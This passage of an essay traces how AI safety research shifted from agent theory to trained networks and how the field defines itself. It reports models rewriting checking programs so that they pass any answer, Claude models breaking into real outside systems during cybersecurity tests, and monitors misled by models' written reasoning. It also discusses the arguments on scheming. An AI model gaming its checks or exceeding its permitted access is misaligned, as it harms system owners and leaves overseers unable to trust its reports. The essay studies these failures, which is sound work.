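One attempt to measure the shift is a 2026 dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, a major paper or a grant. "Foundations and strategy", which includes agent foundations and philosophical work on global risks, falls from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical work such as interpretability and testing rises to about 60%.

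The first period has only nine events, so 67% means six. The last period has about ten times as many, so 6% means about five. On these figures, work on foundations stayed small while the rest of the field grew. Even that may be too precise, because the counts partly reflect how hard the compiler searched. The events of recent years come from a detailed search of original documents, while those of the early years come from retrospective accounts.

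The dataset also counts preprints by searching for key phrases:

| Search | 2021 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability and related terms | 69 | 657 | 10 times |
| Learning from human feedback and related terms | 25 | 1,777 | 71 times |
| All AI safety terms, each paper counted once | 351 | 3,813 | 11 times |

Since 2021, interpretability has grown no faster than AI safety as a whole. For every 100 papers in the general search, there were about 20 on interpretability in 2021 and 17 in 2025, though the searches differ, so this isn't quite a share. Interpretability's rise looks spectacular because it had only about 34 papers in 2020. The area that outgrew the rest was learning from human feedback, which companies use to make their products.

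Searches like these miss research that uses other words. The phrase "agent foundations" hardly appears before 2024, because the research began before the phrase was in use. A peer-reviewed count by year and method would be better evidence. The closest existing work is probably the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, but it sorts papers by type of risk, so it is little help in judging whether experiments replaced theory.

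### Why researchers moved to trained networks

The simplest explanation is that deep learning worked and researchers followed the evidence. This fits the early movers well. Christiano made his argument in 2016, when the most impressive networks played games or labelled pictures and no language model was good enough to sell. According to Ngo, Amodei wrote a long, unreleased document around 2018 arguing that a "big blob of compute" would be enough for AGI. Leike told DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that AGI might be about six years away, and hardly anyone else at DeepMind agreed. These early movers were right about the method, though Ngo notes that Amodei and Leike expected AGI by now.

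Ngo thinks this explanation flatters the field. He worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, and he argues that money, prestige and closeness to power led researchers to accept weak arguments for building more capable systems and calling it alignment. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which works in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one.
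2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is 73%.
3. Further training adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher.

Around 2018, Christiano, Leike and Geoffrey Irving each proposed a way to supervise systems too capable for a person to check unaided. In Irving's proposal, two AIs debate in front of a human judge. RLHF was supposed to be a first step towards such schemes. According to Ngo, the next step more or less never came, and the researchers' work in the meantime is hard to distinguish from that of someone who only wanted more capable AI.

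RLHF was certainly useful. OpenAI found that its raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit because the model was trained to please those same raters, and Ngo accepts that the real benefit could be much smaller. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had doubted that the method would work, but later said that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

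Several people have answered this account, including some whom it criticises:

- **Christiano** has argued that RLHF mattered less to ChatGPT than people think, and that avoiding it would only have hidden what models could do, so that progress came later and more abruptly. He also told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2, as a recent book on DeepMind implies he did.
- **Irving**, who has since moved to Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote that safety work in companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it were correct in many cases, but "uneasy to live in day to day".
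- **Marks** defends trying the simple method first. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the debating helped or whether the human feedback had done everything. He also thinks it nearly inevitable that alignment research makes AI more commercially valuable, because many of the faults that annoy customers are failures of alignment.

Yudkowsky's view of one OpenAI paper complicates Ngo's case. The paper, on using human feedback to train models to summarise text, showed that when a model is optimised too strongly for its reward model's scores, the scores keep rising while people start to like the summaries less. Yudkowsky was pleased that the team had expected this breakdown and measured it. When a commenter pointed this out, Ngo said it moved him somewhat towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.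 After readers produced contrary evidence, he also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on how models improve with scale.

Motives are hard to establish from outside, and some of the evidence is against this explanation. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, another OpenAI researcher, left the company for a small organisation that does alignment theory, which would be a strange move for someone seeking money or prestige. Grants don't explain the rise of interpretability either. The 2026 dataset lists only about $1 million in grants specifically for it, over all years, though it excludes companies' own research budgets, which probably provided most of the money.

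Incentives can also shift the field without biasing anyone's judgement. In early 2023, ACS, a research group in Prague, discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including letting them write out their thoughts. Its members decided not to publish the ideas and continued working on theory. One member recalls that the group then struggled to keep people and raise money until 2026, and that nobody gets credit for holding back. If groups like this stay small while others grow, the field will move towards the companies' methods.

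A third explanation is that alignment became useful to people who had never cared about it. GPT-3 could do many things in 2020, but getting it to do them took skill, and anyone who wanted to sell a language model had to solve that problem. The AI professor who remembers the sanitised version of safety also remembers an earlier period when students wanted to work on alignment and their supervisors called it a waste of time. Within a few years most of the profession accepted alignment as a central technical problem, usually adding that it wasn't an existential risk.

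This explains the paper counts better than the other two explanations do. The few hundred people who had been worried about superintelligence couldn't have produced a seventyfold rise in papers on human feedback just by changing their minds. Most of the authors must have been new, and many probably regard RLHF as ordinary engineering. The average paper changed mainly because different people were writing the papers. The evidence seems to better explain why researchers switched before 2020, and money and prestige may explain why so many of them ended up inside the companies.

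### MIRI stops doing most of its research

MIRI is a useful test because it did more than any other organisation to define the original subject, and it did not simply follow the rest of the field to trained networks. In 2018, after the 2016 agenda on machine learning, it began keeping most of its new research private by default, partly because it feared that its ideas would help others build more capable AI. In 2024 it shifted its priority from technical research to communications and policy. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments would have to stop the development of more powerful systems.

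The mathematics didn't produce a method that anyone could apply to a language model, and donors lost interest in theory that ignored how real systems work. This could mean that the old conception of AI had failed, but MIRI's explanation is roughly that the problem was too hard. MIRI's view of the danger hardly changed. The book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025 is about superintelligence, as Yudkowsky's writing was in 2001, although the machine in it is now a neural network trained by companies.

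Work on agent foundations also continued after MIRI turned away from research. Ngo, who began with quite different work, now spends most of his time on agent foundations and supervises trainees in it. He hopes to apply the theory to neural networks that other people build.

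## How the conception of AI changes which risks come first

MIRI kept its view of the danger when companies turned to trained networks, but its explanation of the cause had to change. In the classical argument, people state a goal badly and the machine pursues exactly what they stated. Nobody writes a goal into a trained network, so it can end up with the wrong one even if its developers correctly specify what they want. Other properties of today's systems, such as speed and breadth, lead to harms that don't depend on the machine having goals.

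### A goal learned wrongly

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The network got a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

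The reward was correct, since only the coin earned it. But throughout training, going right and going for the coin had earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in an unfamiliar situation a system keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal from the one training rewarded. They consider it potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence. A capable network can go much further in the wrong direction than one that has an accident at the first enemy.

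The researchers use a formal definition to decide whether behaviour such as running to the right reflects a goal. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour, one in which it is maximising some reward and one in which it is a device that follows a fixed pattern without aiming at anything. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the system scores badly and the reward explanation makes its actions more probable than the fixed-pattern explanation does. This is close to Yudkowsky's rule that we should attribute a goal only when doing so gives a better description.

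The effect is easy to overstate. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained the standard way still got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. A character can hit a coin by accident on its way somewhere else, and the small difference may only mean that the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues made the network much better at going for the coin by placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. This remedy works if developers know which coincidence to break, as they do in a game with one coin. The problem is harder to fix when an agent comes to treat a means to the goal as a goal in itself. In another of the team's games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, which were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests,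 although spare keys earned nothing.

### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the reward itself measures the wrong thing, as when the cleaning robot covers its own camera. It needs a different remedy from goal misgeneralisation, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists the two as synonyms or close relatives. More varied levels would have helped in CoinRun, but they don't help if cheating earns reward in every level.

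Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task where they could measure cheating exactly. A language model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 13, for example, it could answer 2 × 5 + 3. It receives one file for the answer and another with the program that checks it, and it can change both. Training rewards the model if the check passes. The researchers separately recorded whether the arithmetic was right, but didn't use that in training.

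The experiment had three stages:

1. The team collected about 16,000 attempts by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, which nobody had asked for.
2. They trained smaller models to imitate the collected attempts.
3. They trained those models further by trial and error on 4,000 new problems, with a reward for passing the check.

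When the team skipped the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat. With that stage included, one 7-billion-parameter model ended up cheating on more than 96% of problems, almost always by rewriting the check so that it passed any answer.

The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the tests the model could see, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards. In a related model specialised for code, it rose from 4% to 41%. The models also cheated in a different way on HumanEval, copying expected answers from the visible tests into their programs, so they had learned something more general than how to disable one check.

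These figures are less exact than those for the arithmetic game, because another AI model judged what counted as cheating, and it agreed with human judges only moderately to substantially. One Llama model never learned to cheat, even after imitating the contaminated examples. Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage kept cheating near zero, but this requires knowing which examples are bad, which is easy in arithmetic and much harder for legal advice.

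Training can have still wider effects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as the claim that AIs should enslave humans, while the original never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The effect didn't appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance for a class. It seems to depend on whether the examples portray an assistant that harms its user, not on the code alone.

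*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation of emergent misalignment than the popular one, which is that the model takes on an evil character. Before any harmful training, the researchers used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each test question was to the training examples. The more similar the question, the more harmful the answers became after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance from the training examples and harm. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, while keeping the content the same, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. If this holds up, developers could predict some of the damage before training, though they would still have to notice that the training data was harmful.

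In September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

### Does the classical argument apply to trained networks?

Goal misgeneralisation could strengthen the classical argument, because it is another way for a capable machine to end up with the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on how often training produces goals that are dangerous, not just different from what was intended.

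The worst case is scheming, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, set out a "counting argument" for expecting it. A system that is honestly trying to do its task needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because all of them give it a reason to behave well until training is over. There are therefore many more possible schemers than honest systems that do well in training, so, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

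In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning gives absurd results elsewhere. Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of such numbers. A function can fit all 992 examples and give any answers to the other 99,999,008 pairs, so nearly all the functions that fit the examples are wrong nearly everywhere else. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new sums, but such networks do generalise.

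Bad networks are possible, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks often had weights close to those that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope think it is a mistake to treat every possible network as equally likely to result from training.

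They also doubt that a network contains a goal in the sense the argument needs. Carlsmith says some writers picture a planning engine with a separate slot for a goal, which would pursue any new goal put there just as well. Belrose and Pope think a network learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and "goal" is our summary of them. They imagine a hospital program that generates possible plans for an operation and chooses the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Generating more plans would probably turn up one that the second network wrongly rates as low-risk, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever. It wouldn't lead the program to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery.

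Defenders of the counting argument have several replies. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why it won't happen. He concedes that this is "not especially principled", and Belrose and Pope answer that people could have made the same argument about networks failing on new data. Another reply is that networks generalise well partly because engineers spent years finding methods that work, and nobody has yet done the same to prevent scheming. *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the general form of such arguments, which requires that we have no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. The disagreement is then about whether training supplies such a reason.

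CoinRun suggests that it supplies only part of one. The network did generalise to new levels, as Belrose and Pope would expect. "Go right" was a real pattern in the training data, and it worked in every new level where the coin was in its usual place. It failed when the coin was moved, because going right and reaching the coin no longer went together as they always had in training. Success at adding new numbers tells us little about this kind of failure, because the new sums followed the same rule as the old ones.

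Belrose and Pope also answer this, using the example of a frog. A frog that snaps at small black dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies, as long as most black dots are flies, and they see no further fact about which of the two the frog is really after. In their view, training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That is reasonable for frogs because their surroundings change slowly, but people keep giving AI systems new powers and tasks, so the situations that matter most may be ones that nobody included in training.

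The objection seems to defeat the claim that scheming is likely simply because there are more possible schemers. Instrumental convergence would still give a machine with a long-term goal a reason to behave well during training, but someone would have to show that training tends to produce such goals. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which supports its main thesis with an analogy to evolution. Langosco and colleagues also use that analogy, noting that evolution selected people for reproduction but produced people who care more about food and love. Their experiments are better evidence than the analogy, but they support only the weaker claim that a system's goal can differ from the one its training rewarded.

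### Speed and scale

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares suddenly fell nearly 1,000 points, then quickly recovered most of the loss and ended the day 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The SEC and CFTC, the two American regulators that investigated, traced the crash to one large investor who wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the stock market.

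The investor used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The rule probably sounded cautious, because heavy trading normally means there are plenty of buyers. But suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast trading programs pass those contracts back and forth among themselves, volume might rise to 30,000, and the program would then sell 2,700 although nobody new wants to own them. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' warning that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb more sales.

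The program that set this off followed a rule simple enough to explain in one sentence. It was neither learned nor general, and it had no goal that conflicted with its owner's. The danger came from how fast it interacted with other programs, so a safety researcher who studied only learned systems would have missed it. Such interactions can occur without learning, though learning may make them harder to anticipate.

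Scale can also do harm without any interaction. A system that is wrong 0.1% of the time makes 10,000 errors in 10 million decisions. A clerk with the same error rate who handled 50 cases a day would make one error every 20 working days, and a colleague might well catch it. At five minutes per decision, checking all of the system's decisions would take more than 400 people a year. Four people could check 1% of them in that time, which would uncover about 100 errors and give a good estimate of the error rate, but about 9,900 errors would remain.

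Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two banks each wrongly refuse one good borrower in 1,000. If their errors are independent, only one good borrower in a million is refused by both. If both use the same model, that share rises to one in 1,000, because the two banks wrongly refuse the same people.

### Opacity

When people can't work out how a system reaches its outputs, they have to rely mainly on testing it, which reveals less than it appears to. If a system passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million decisions. Even that estimate assumes that real cases resemble the tests. Someone who tested the CoinRun network on a million levels with the coin at the far right would have learned nothing about what it does when the coin is somewhere else.

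Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour as serious as that in its cybersecurity incidents. The company had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. Failures can also be hard to recognise after they happen. In July 2026 Anthropic thought, largely on the basis of the models' written reasoning, that they had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It then re-ran parts of the most serious incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly went ahead anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. By September the company regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote. Some of its new automatic monitors would also have missed this incident, because they accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

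People affected by a decision also can't effectively dispute a reason that nobody can give them. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that one of the program's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with high scores but received no explanation of the scores, so they didn't know what had made an application suspicious, and parents didn't know what to contest. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

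The program was only one cause. The law let officials demand a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, and officials singled out some families without using software. But a person did formally review the program's selections, which is the safeguard most often proposed for automated decisions, and the review achieved little because the reviewer was given no reasons for the selections.

None of this requires an especially capable system. If AI is dangerous because it is opaque, a program that decides who gets benefits may deserve attention before a far more capable one that only plays Go.

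### Breadth

A general model can write threats as easily as polite letters, which makes it more useful to a blackmailer than a spam filter. Developers can train it to refuse some requests, but the same abilities are useful for legitimate work, and requests often don't show who is making them.

AI systems can be misused even if they are narrow. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites research by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals on whether drug-discovery methods could be used to design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX. People needed specialist knowledge to do that. A general model can also supply some of that knowledge, so more people could attempt something similar.

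Misuse has a prominent place in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with its focus on general-purpose systems. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* summarises its three categories:

- **Malicious use** ranges from crime and the manipulation of opinion to cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** include unreliable behaviour and a possible loss of control over AI.
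- **Systemic risks** include effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

The classical argument concerns only loss of control, which is one part of one category. The categories reflect what general systems already do. For example, CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images under malicious use, and none of these requires a machine with a goal of its own. The categories don't rank the risks, though, and a rare event can matter more than several common ones.

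Breadth also makes people more likely to depend on an AI system. A calculator took over arithmetic, but people still had to decide what to calculate and what to do with the result. Workers who lose one task to a narrow machine can usually move to another. If the same system can soon do the new task too, they have fewer alternatives, and an employer who relies on it for everything can't easily return to human staff. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes that in February 2026 the report still concluded that AI agents complement people rather than replace them. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since jumped, which makes that conclusion less secure.

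### Catastrophe without a single superhuman agent

So far these risks fall short of extinction, and many people treat existential risk as a separate subject that begins with superintelligence. Kasirzadeh argues against this separation by distinguishing two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive version, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

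An electricity grid is a simple example of how this could work. Suppose three lines can each carry 100 units of power, and each carries 60. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and the grid keeps working. Now suppose demand slowly rises until each line carries 70. Nothing has visibly gone wrong, but if one line fails, the other two must carry 105 each, so they fail as well. The same fault now brings down the whole grid because there is less spare capacity.

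Kasirzadeh applies this reasoning to economic, political and military systems. In a scenario set in 2040, convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals attack power grids through household devices, surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a government that nobody trusts will struggle to respond to an attack on the grid. The scenario describes how a societal collapse could happen, but it isn't evidence that one is likely.

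*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that might not involve a collapse. It argues that economies and governments serve people even as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly, less obviously, because these institutions have always needed human work. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies have to please consumers to earn their money, and most consumers have that money because employers need their work.

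If AI does the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken:

1. Companies that replace people with AI outcompete those that don't, so income from work shrinks, and with it people's power as consumers.
2. A state that gets its money from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and strikes no longer threaten anyone.
3. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse the earlier changes.

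People might remain comfortable for a long time while losing their say in what the economy is for. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land or energy because AI systems put both to more profitable use. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, without seeking power or deceiving anyone, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems isn't enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as involving many agents and no single defining event.

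The two accounts assume different levels of AI capability. What Kasirzadeh describes could happen with systems well below human level at most things, provided that enough of them do damage at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that compete successfully with people in almost every role, including companionship. They drop the single agent and the sudden takeover, but they keep human-level general AI, in the form of a whole economy of such systems. Their paper is therefore poor evidence that the field now worries about narrow pattern-learners.

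Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts consider only feedback that makes matters worse. People react to what they expect. For example, rumours that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which causes the failure. If many people expect AI to take their jobs or influence, they may organise against it, and governments may restrict it, long before the process is complete. Jedlička thinks such conflict could be one of the most serious disruptions.

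This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends current trends, but it is less accurate about the two papers. Kasirzadeh includes resistance, for instance to surveillance, although governments respond to it with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, and answer that those who profit from it would gain influence over the laws and culture that people would need to resist it. Their argument also implies that resistance is most likely to work early, while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. If so, the order of priorities depends on timing as well as severity, so measures to preserve people's bargaining power could be urgent even if the catastrophe they are meant to prevent is decades away.

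The evidence for these risks varies a great deal in kind:

| Property | Mechanism | Risk | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned goals | Training rewards a coincidence or a loophole as well as the intended behaviour | A capable system pursues the wrong goal | Experiments on games and language models; a takeover remains an argument |
| Speed and scale | Programs react to each other, or repeat an error, before people can step in | Sudden disruption; thousands of wrong decisions | The 2010 flash crash, which a simple fixed rule set off |
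| Opacity | Nobody can examine the reasons for an output | Failures that people don't foresee, notice or successfully dispute | Dutch childcare benefits; cybersecurity incidents that audits didn't predict |
| Breadth | One set of abilities serves harmless and harmful purposes | Misuse | Fraud, blackmail and fake images already occur; mass-casualty weapons are a forecast |
| Breadth | The same systems can do the jobs that displaced workers would move to | Dependence and gradual disempowerment | Mostly argument, with unclear early signs in employment |
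| Wide use in connected systems | Small harms use up society's spare capacity | Accumulative collapse | Scenarios, and comparisons with power grids and markets |

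## What the field calls itself and what it counts as its own

The term "AI safety" can now cover both people who fear a superhuman machine with the wrong goal and people who audit programs that detect benefit fraud. The field's original name would have covered only the first group. People have since used at least five other names, and each reflects an assumption about the systems being studied.

### Six names

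The field's first name, "Friendly AI", came from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The term implied a mind at or above human level whose goals a designer could deliberately build in. Yudkowsky meant "Friendly" as a technical term for a machine that benefits people, but the word suggests good manners. It also fits badly with the argument that a machine could endanger people without being hostile to them.

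From about 2014, "alignment" took its place. Stuart Russell called for research on "value alignment" that year, and MIRI titled its new research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The term implies a system with something like goals, but no particular design or level of ability, which is probably why it stayed in use when the field moved to language models. Companies also use it for getting a chatbot to follow instructions, but it does not cover most misuse.

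The term "AGI safety" specifies a level of ability. Richard Ngo used it in a 2020 introduction to the subject, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) takes Ngo to mean the whole field, not one branch. They add that Sam Bowman used "AGI safety" and "AI safety" interchangeably in a 2022 guide for newcomers. People now disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra, a product on sale, is AGI, so they can also disagree about whether "AGI safety" covers it.

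The term "AI safety" applies to AI systems of any ability. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses a cleaning robot as its main example, did much to establish the term in 2016, and its meaning continued to broaden afterward. The discussion paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit listed societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and included bias and disruption to jobs among the societal harms.

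Dan Hendrycks and colleagues preferred "ML safety" in 2021. They defined it as machine-learning research that makes adopting machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", meaning distant risks and rare but extreme ones. The name suited workshops at machine-learning conferences, where a talk on AGI might have drawn some suspicion. But it leaves out hand-written programs, such as the one that set off the 2010 flash crash, and it poorly describes work on laws or on the theory of agents.

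The sixth name, "AI security", is the one that governments took up in 2025, although engineers had long used "security" for something more specific.

### Safety and security

Writers usually distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) reserve "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for harm from someone who attacks a system or deliberately exploits it. They compare this to protecting a message that Alice sends to Bob. To guard against random noise, Alice can add a simple checksum, such as the sum of the digits. If she sends 4, 7 and 2 with their sum, 13, and noise turns the 7 into a 1, the digits add up to 7 and Bob knows something is wrong. But an attacker can change both the digits and the sum, so to guard against one Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

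A self-driving car can therefore be safe in ordinary traffic but insecure, because a hacker could take control of it. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, makes the same distinction from within safety engineering, which treats unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event.

Intent is less helpful for separating safety from security when the AI system itself does the attacking. When Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic hadn't intended it, so this was a safety failure, but for the owners of those systems it was an ordinary security breach. A scheming model would raise the same difficulty. Its scheming would come from training that went wrong, which is a safety problem, but most proposed defences, such as restricting the model's permissions and monitoring what it does, come from security.

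The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its announcement said that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change.

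That only partly matched the institute's earlier description of itself. Fearnley and Habli (2025) note in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the institute's list of "safety-relevant properties" had included "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". The examples in the announcement included nothing similar. But loss of control stayed on the agenda, although it is mostly a safety problem by Lin and colleagues' definition. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

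In May 2024 the US AI Safety Institute described its purpose as advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his statement, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He directed the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. The word "demonstrable" seems to leave little room for risks such as an AI takeover, for which the case still rests on argument. The renaming came more than a year before the order that replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage.

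Both governments thus still treated weapons and cyberattacks as part of the work but stopped presenting bias as part of it. Neither gave a general account of what belongs in the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini try to provide one.

### Three conceptions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are philosophers, and they compare three answers to the question of what makes a piece of research AI safety research:

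- **The Safety Conception:** it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems.
- **The Catastrophic Conception:** it exclusively or mainly concerns catastrophic harm from future AI systems.
- **The Engineering Conception:** it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as listing the ways a system could cause harm, estimating how likely each one is and finding ways to reduce the risk.

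They think many researchers would accept the first if asked, but often speak and act as if one of the others were true. They describe this using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which is what its members believe they mean by a word, and its operative concept, which is whatever actually determines how they apply it.

Most of their evidence concerns the Catastrophic Conception. Wikipedia's article on AI safety defines the field as the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harm, then says that it is particularly concerned with existential risk. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion among researchers, says it exists foremost because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. A 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes "the AI safety problem" as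 a possible threat to human survival. Their evidence for the Engineering Conception comes largely from a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which proposed uniting work on ethical and extreme risks under an approach taken from safety engineering.

These examples show that people define the field in incompatible ways. But nearly all of them are definitions and mission statements, which are better evidence of what people believe they mean than of how they use the word. To find out how they use it, one would look at which papers researchers publish as safety research and whom they work with.

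Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept people ought to use. They judge a concept by whether it explains why the typical research programmes in AI safety belong to one field, and whether using it would help reduce the harm that AI causes.

On the first test, they argue that the Catastrophic Conception leaves out too much. Interpretability, training on human feedback and defences against hostile inputs concern present systems at least as much as future ones. Large and small harms can also share a cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because of what was in its training text. The Engineering Conception excludes proposals to license large models and Bostrom's arguments about power-seeking, since neither is engineering. Any conception broader than the Safety Conception would add projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and it is hard to see what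 would then unify the field.

A defender of the Catastrophic Conception can reply that experiments on today's models count because researchers use them to learn about future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate this reply and object that two teams could run much the same experiment, yet only the team that mentioned future systems in its introduction would be doing AI safety. In practice, those would be the people who already accepted the Catastrophic Conception, so the definition works as gatekeeping. This objection seems right, although the Safety Conception has a milder version of the same problem, since it also depends on what researchers aim at.

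For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects and consults experts only by how much they can help reduce harm from AI. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only engineering. Both restrictions exclude some useful projects before anyone has compared their merits, so the first community should prevent more harm. If catastrophic risks deserve most of the money, the first community will still direct it to them, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that these risks don't deserve that much.

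The comparison is unfair because it gives the first community good judgement as well as a broad definition. A broad definition doesn't make funders choose well. They might spend everything on whatever is fashionable or produces results soonest. Few people think cancer research makes medicine worse by leaving out other conditions, and a community with a narrower purpose might do its own job better because its members share methods and can check each other's work.

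Their practical recommendations are more persuasive than that argument. They want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to publish in the same places, and politicians to hear from both. They also think AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders shouldn't insist that applicants present their work as a defence against catastrophe. One can agree with most of this and still think that some problems need their own name and specialists.

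### Four cases

The three conceptions give different results for specific pieces of work:

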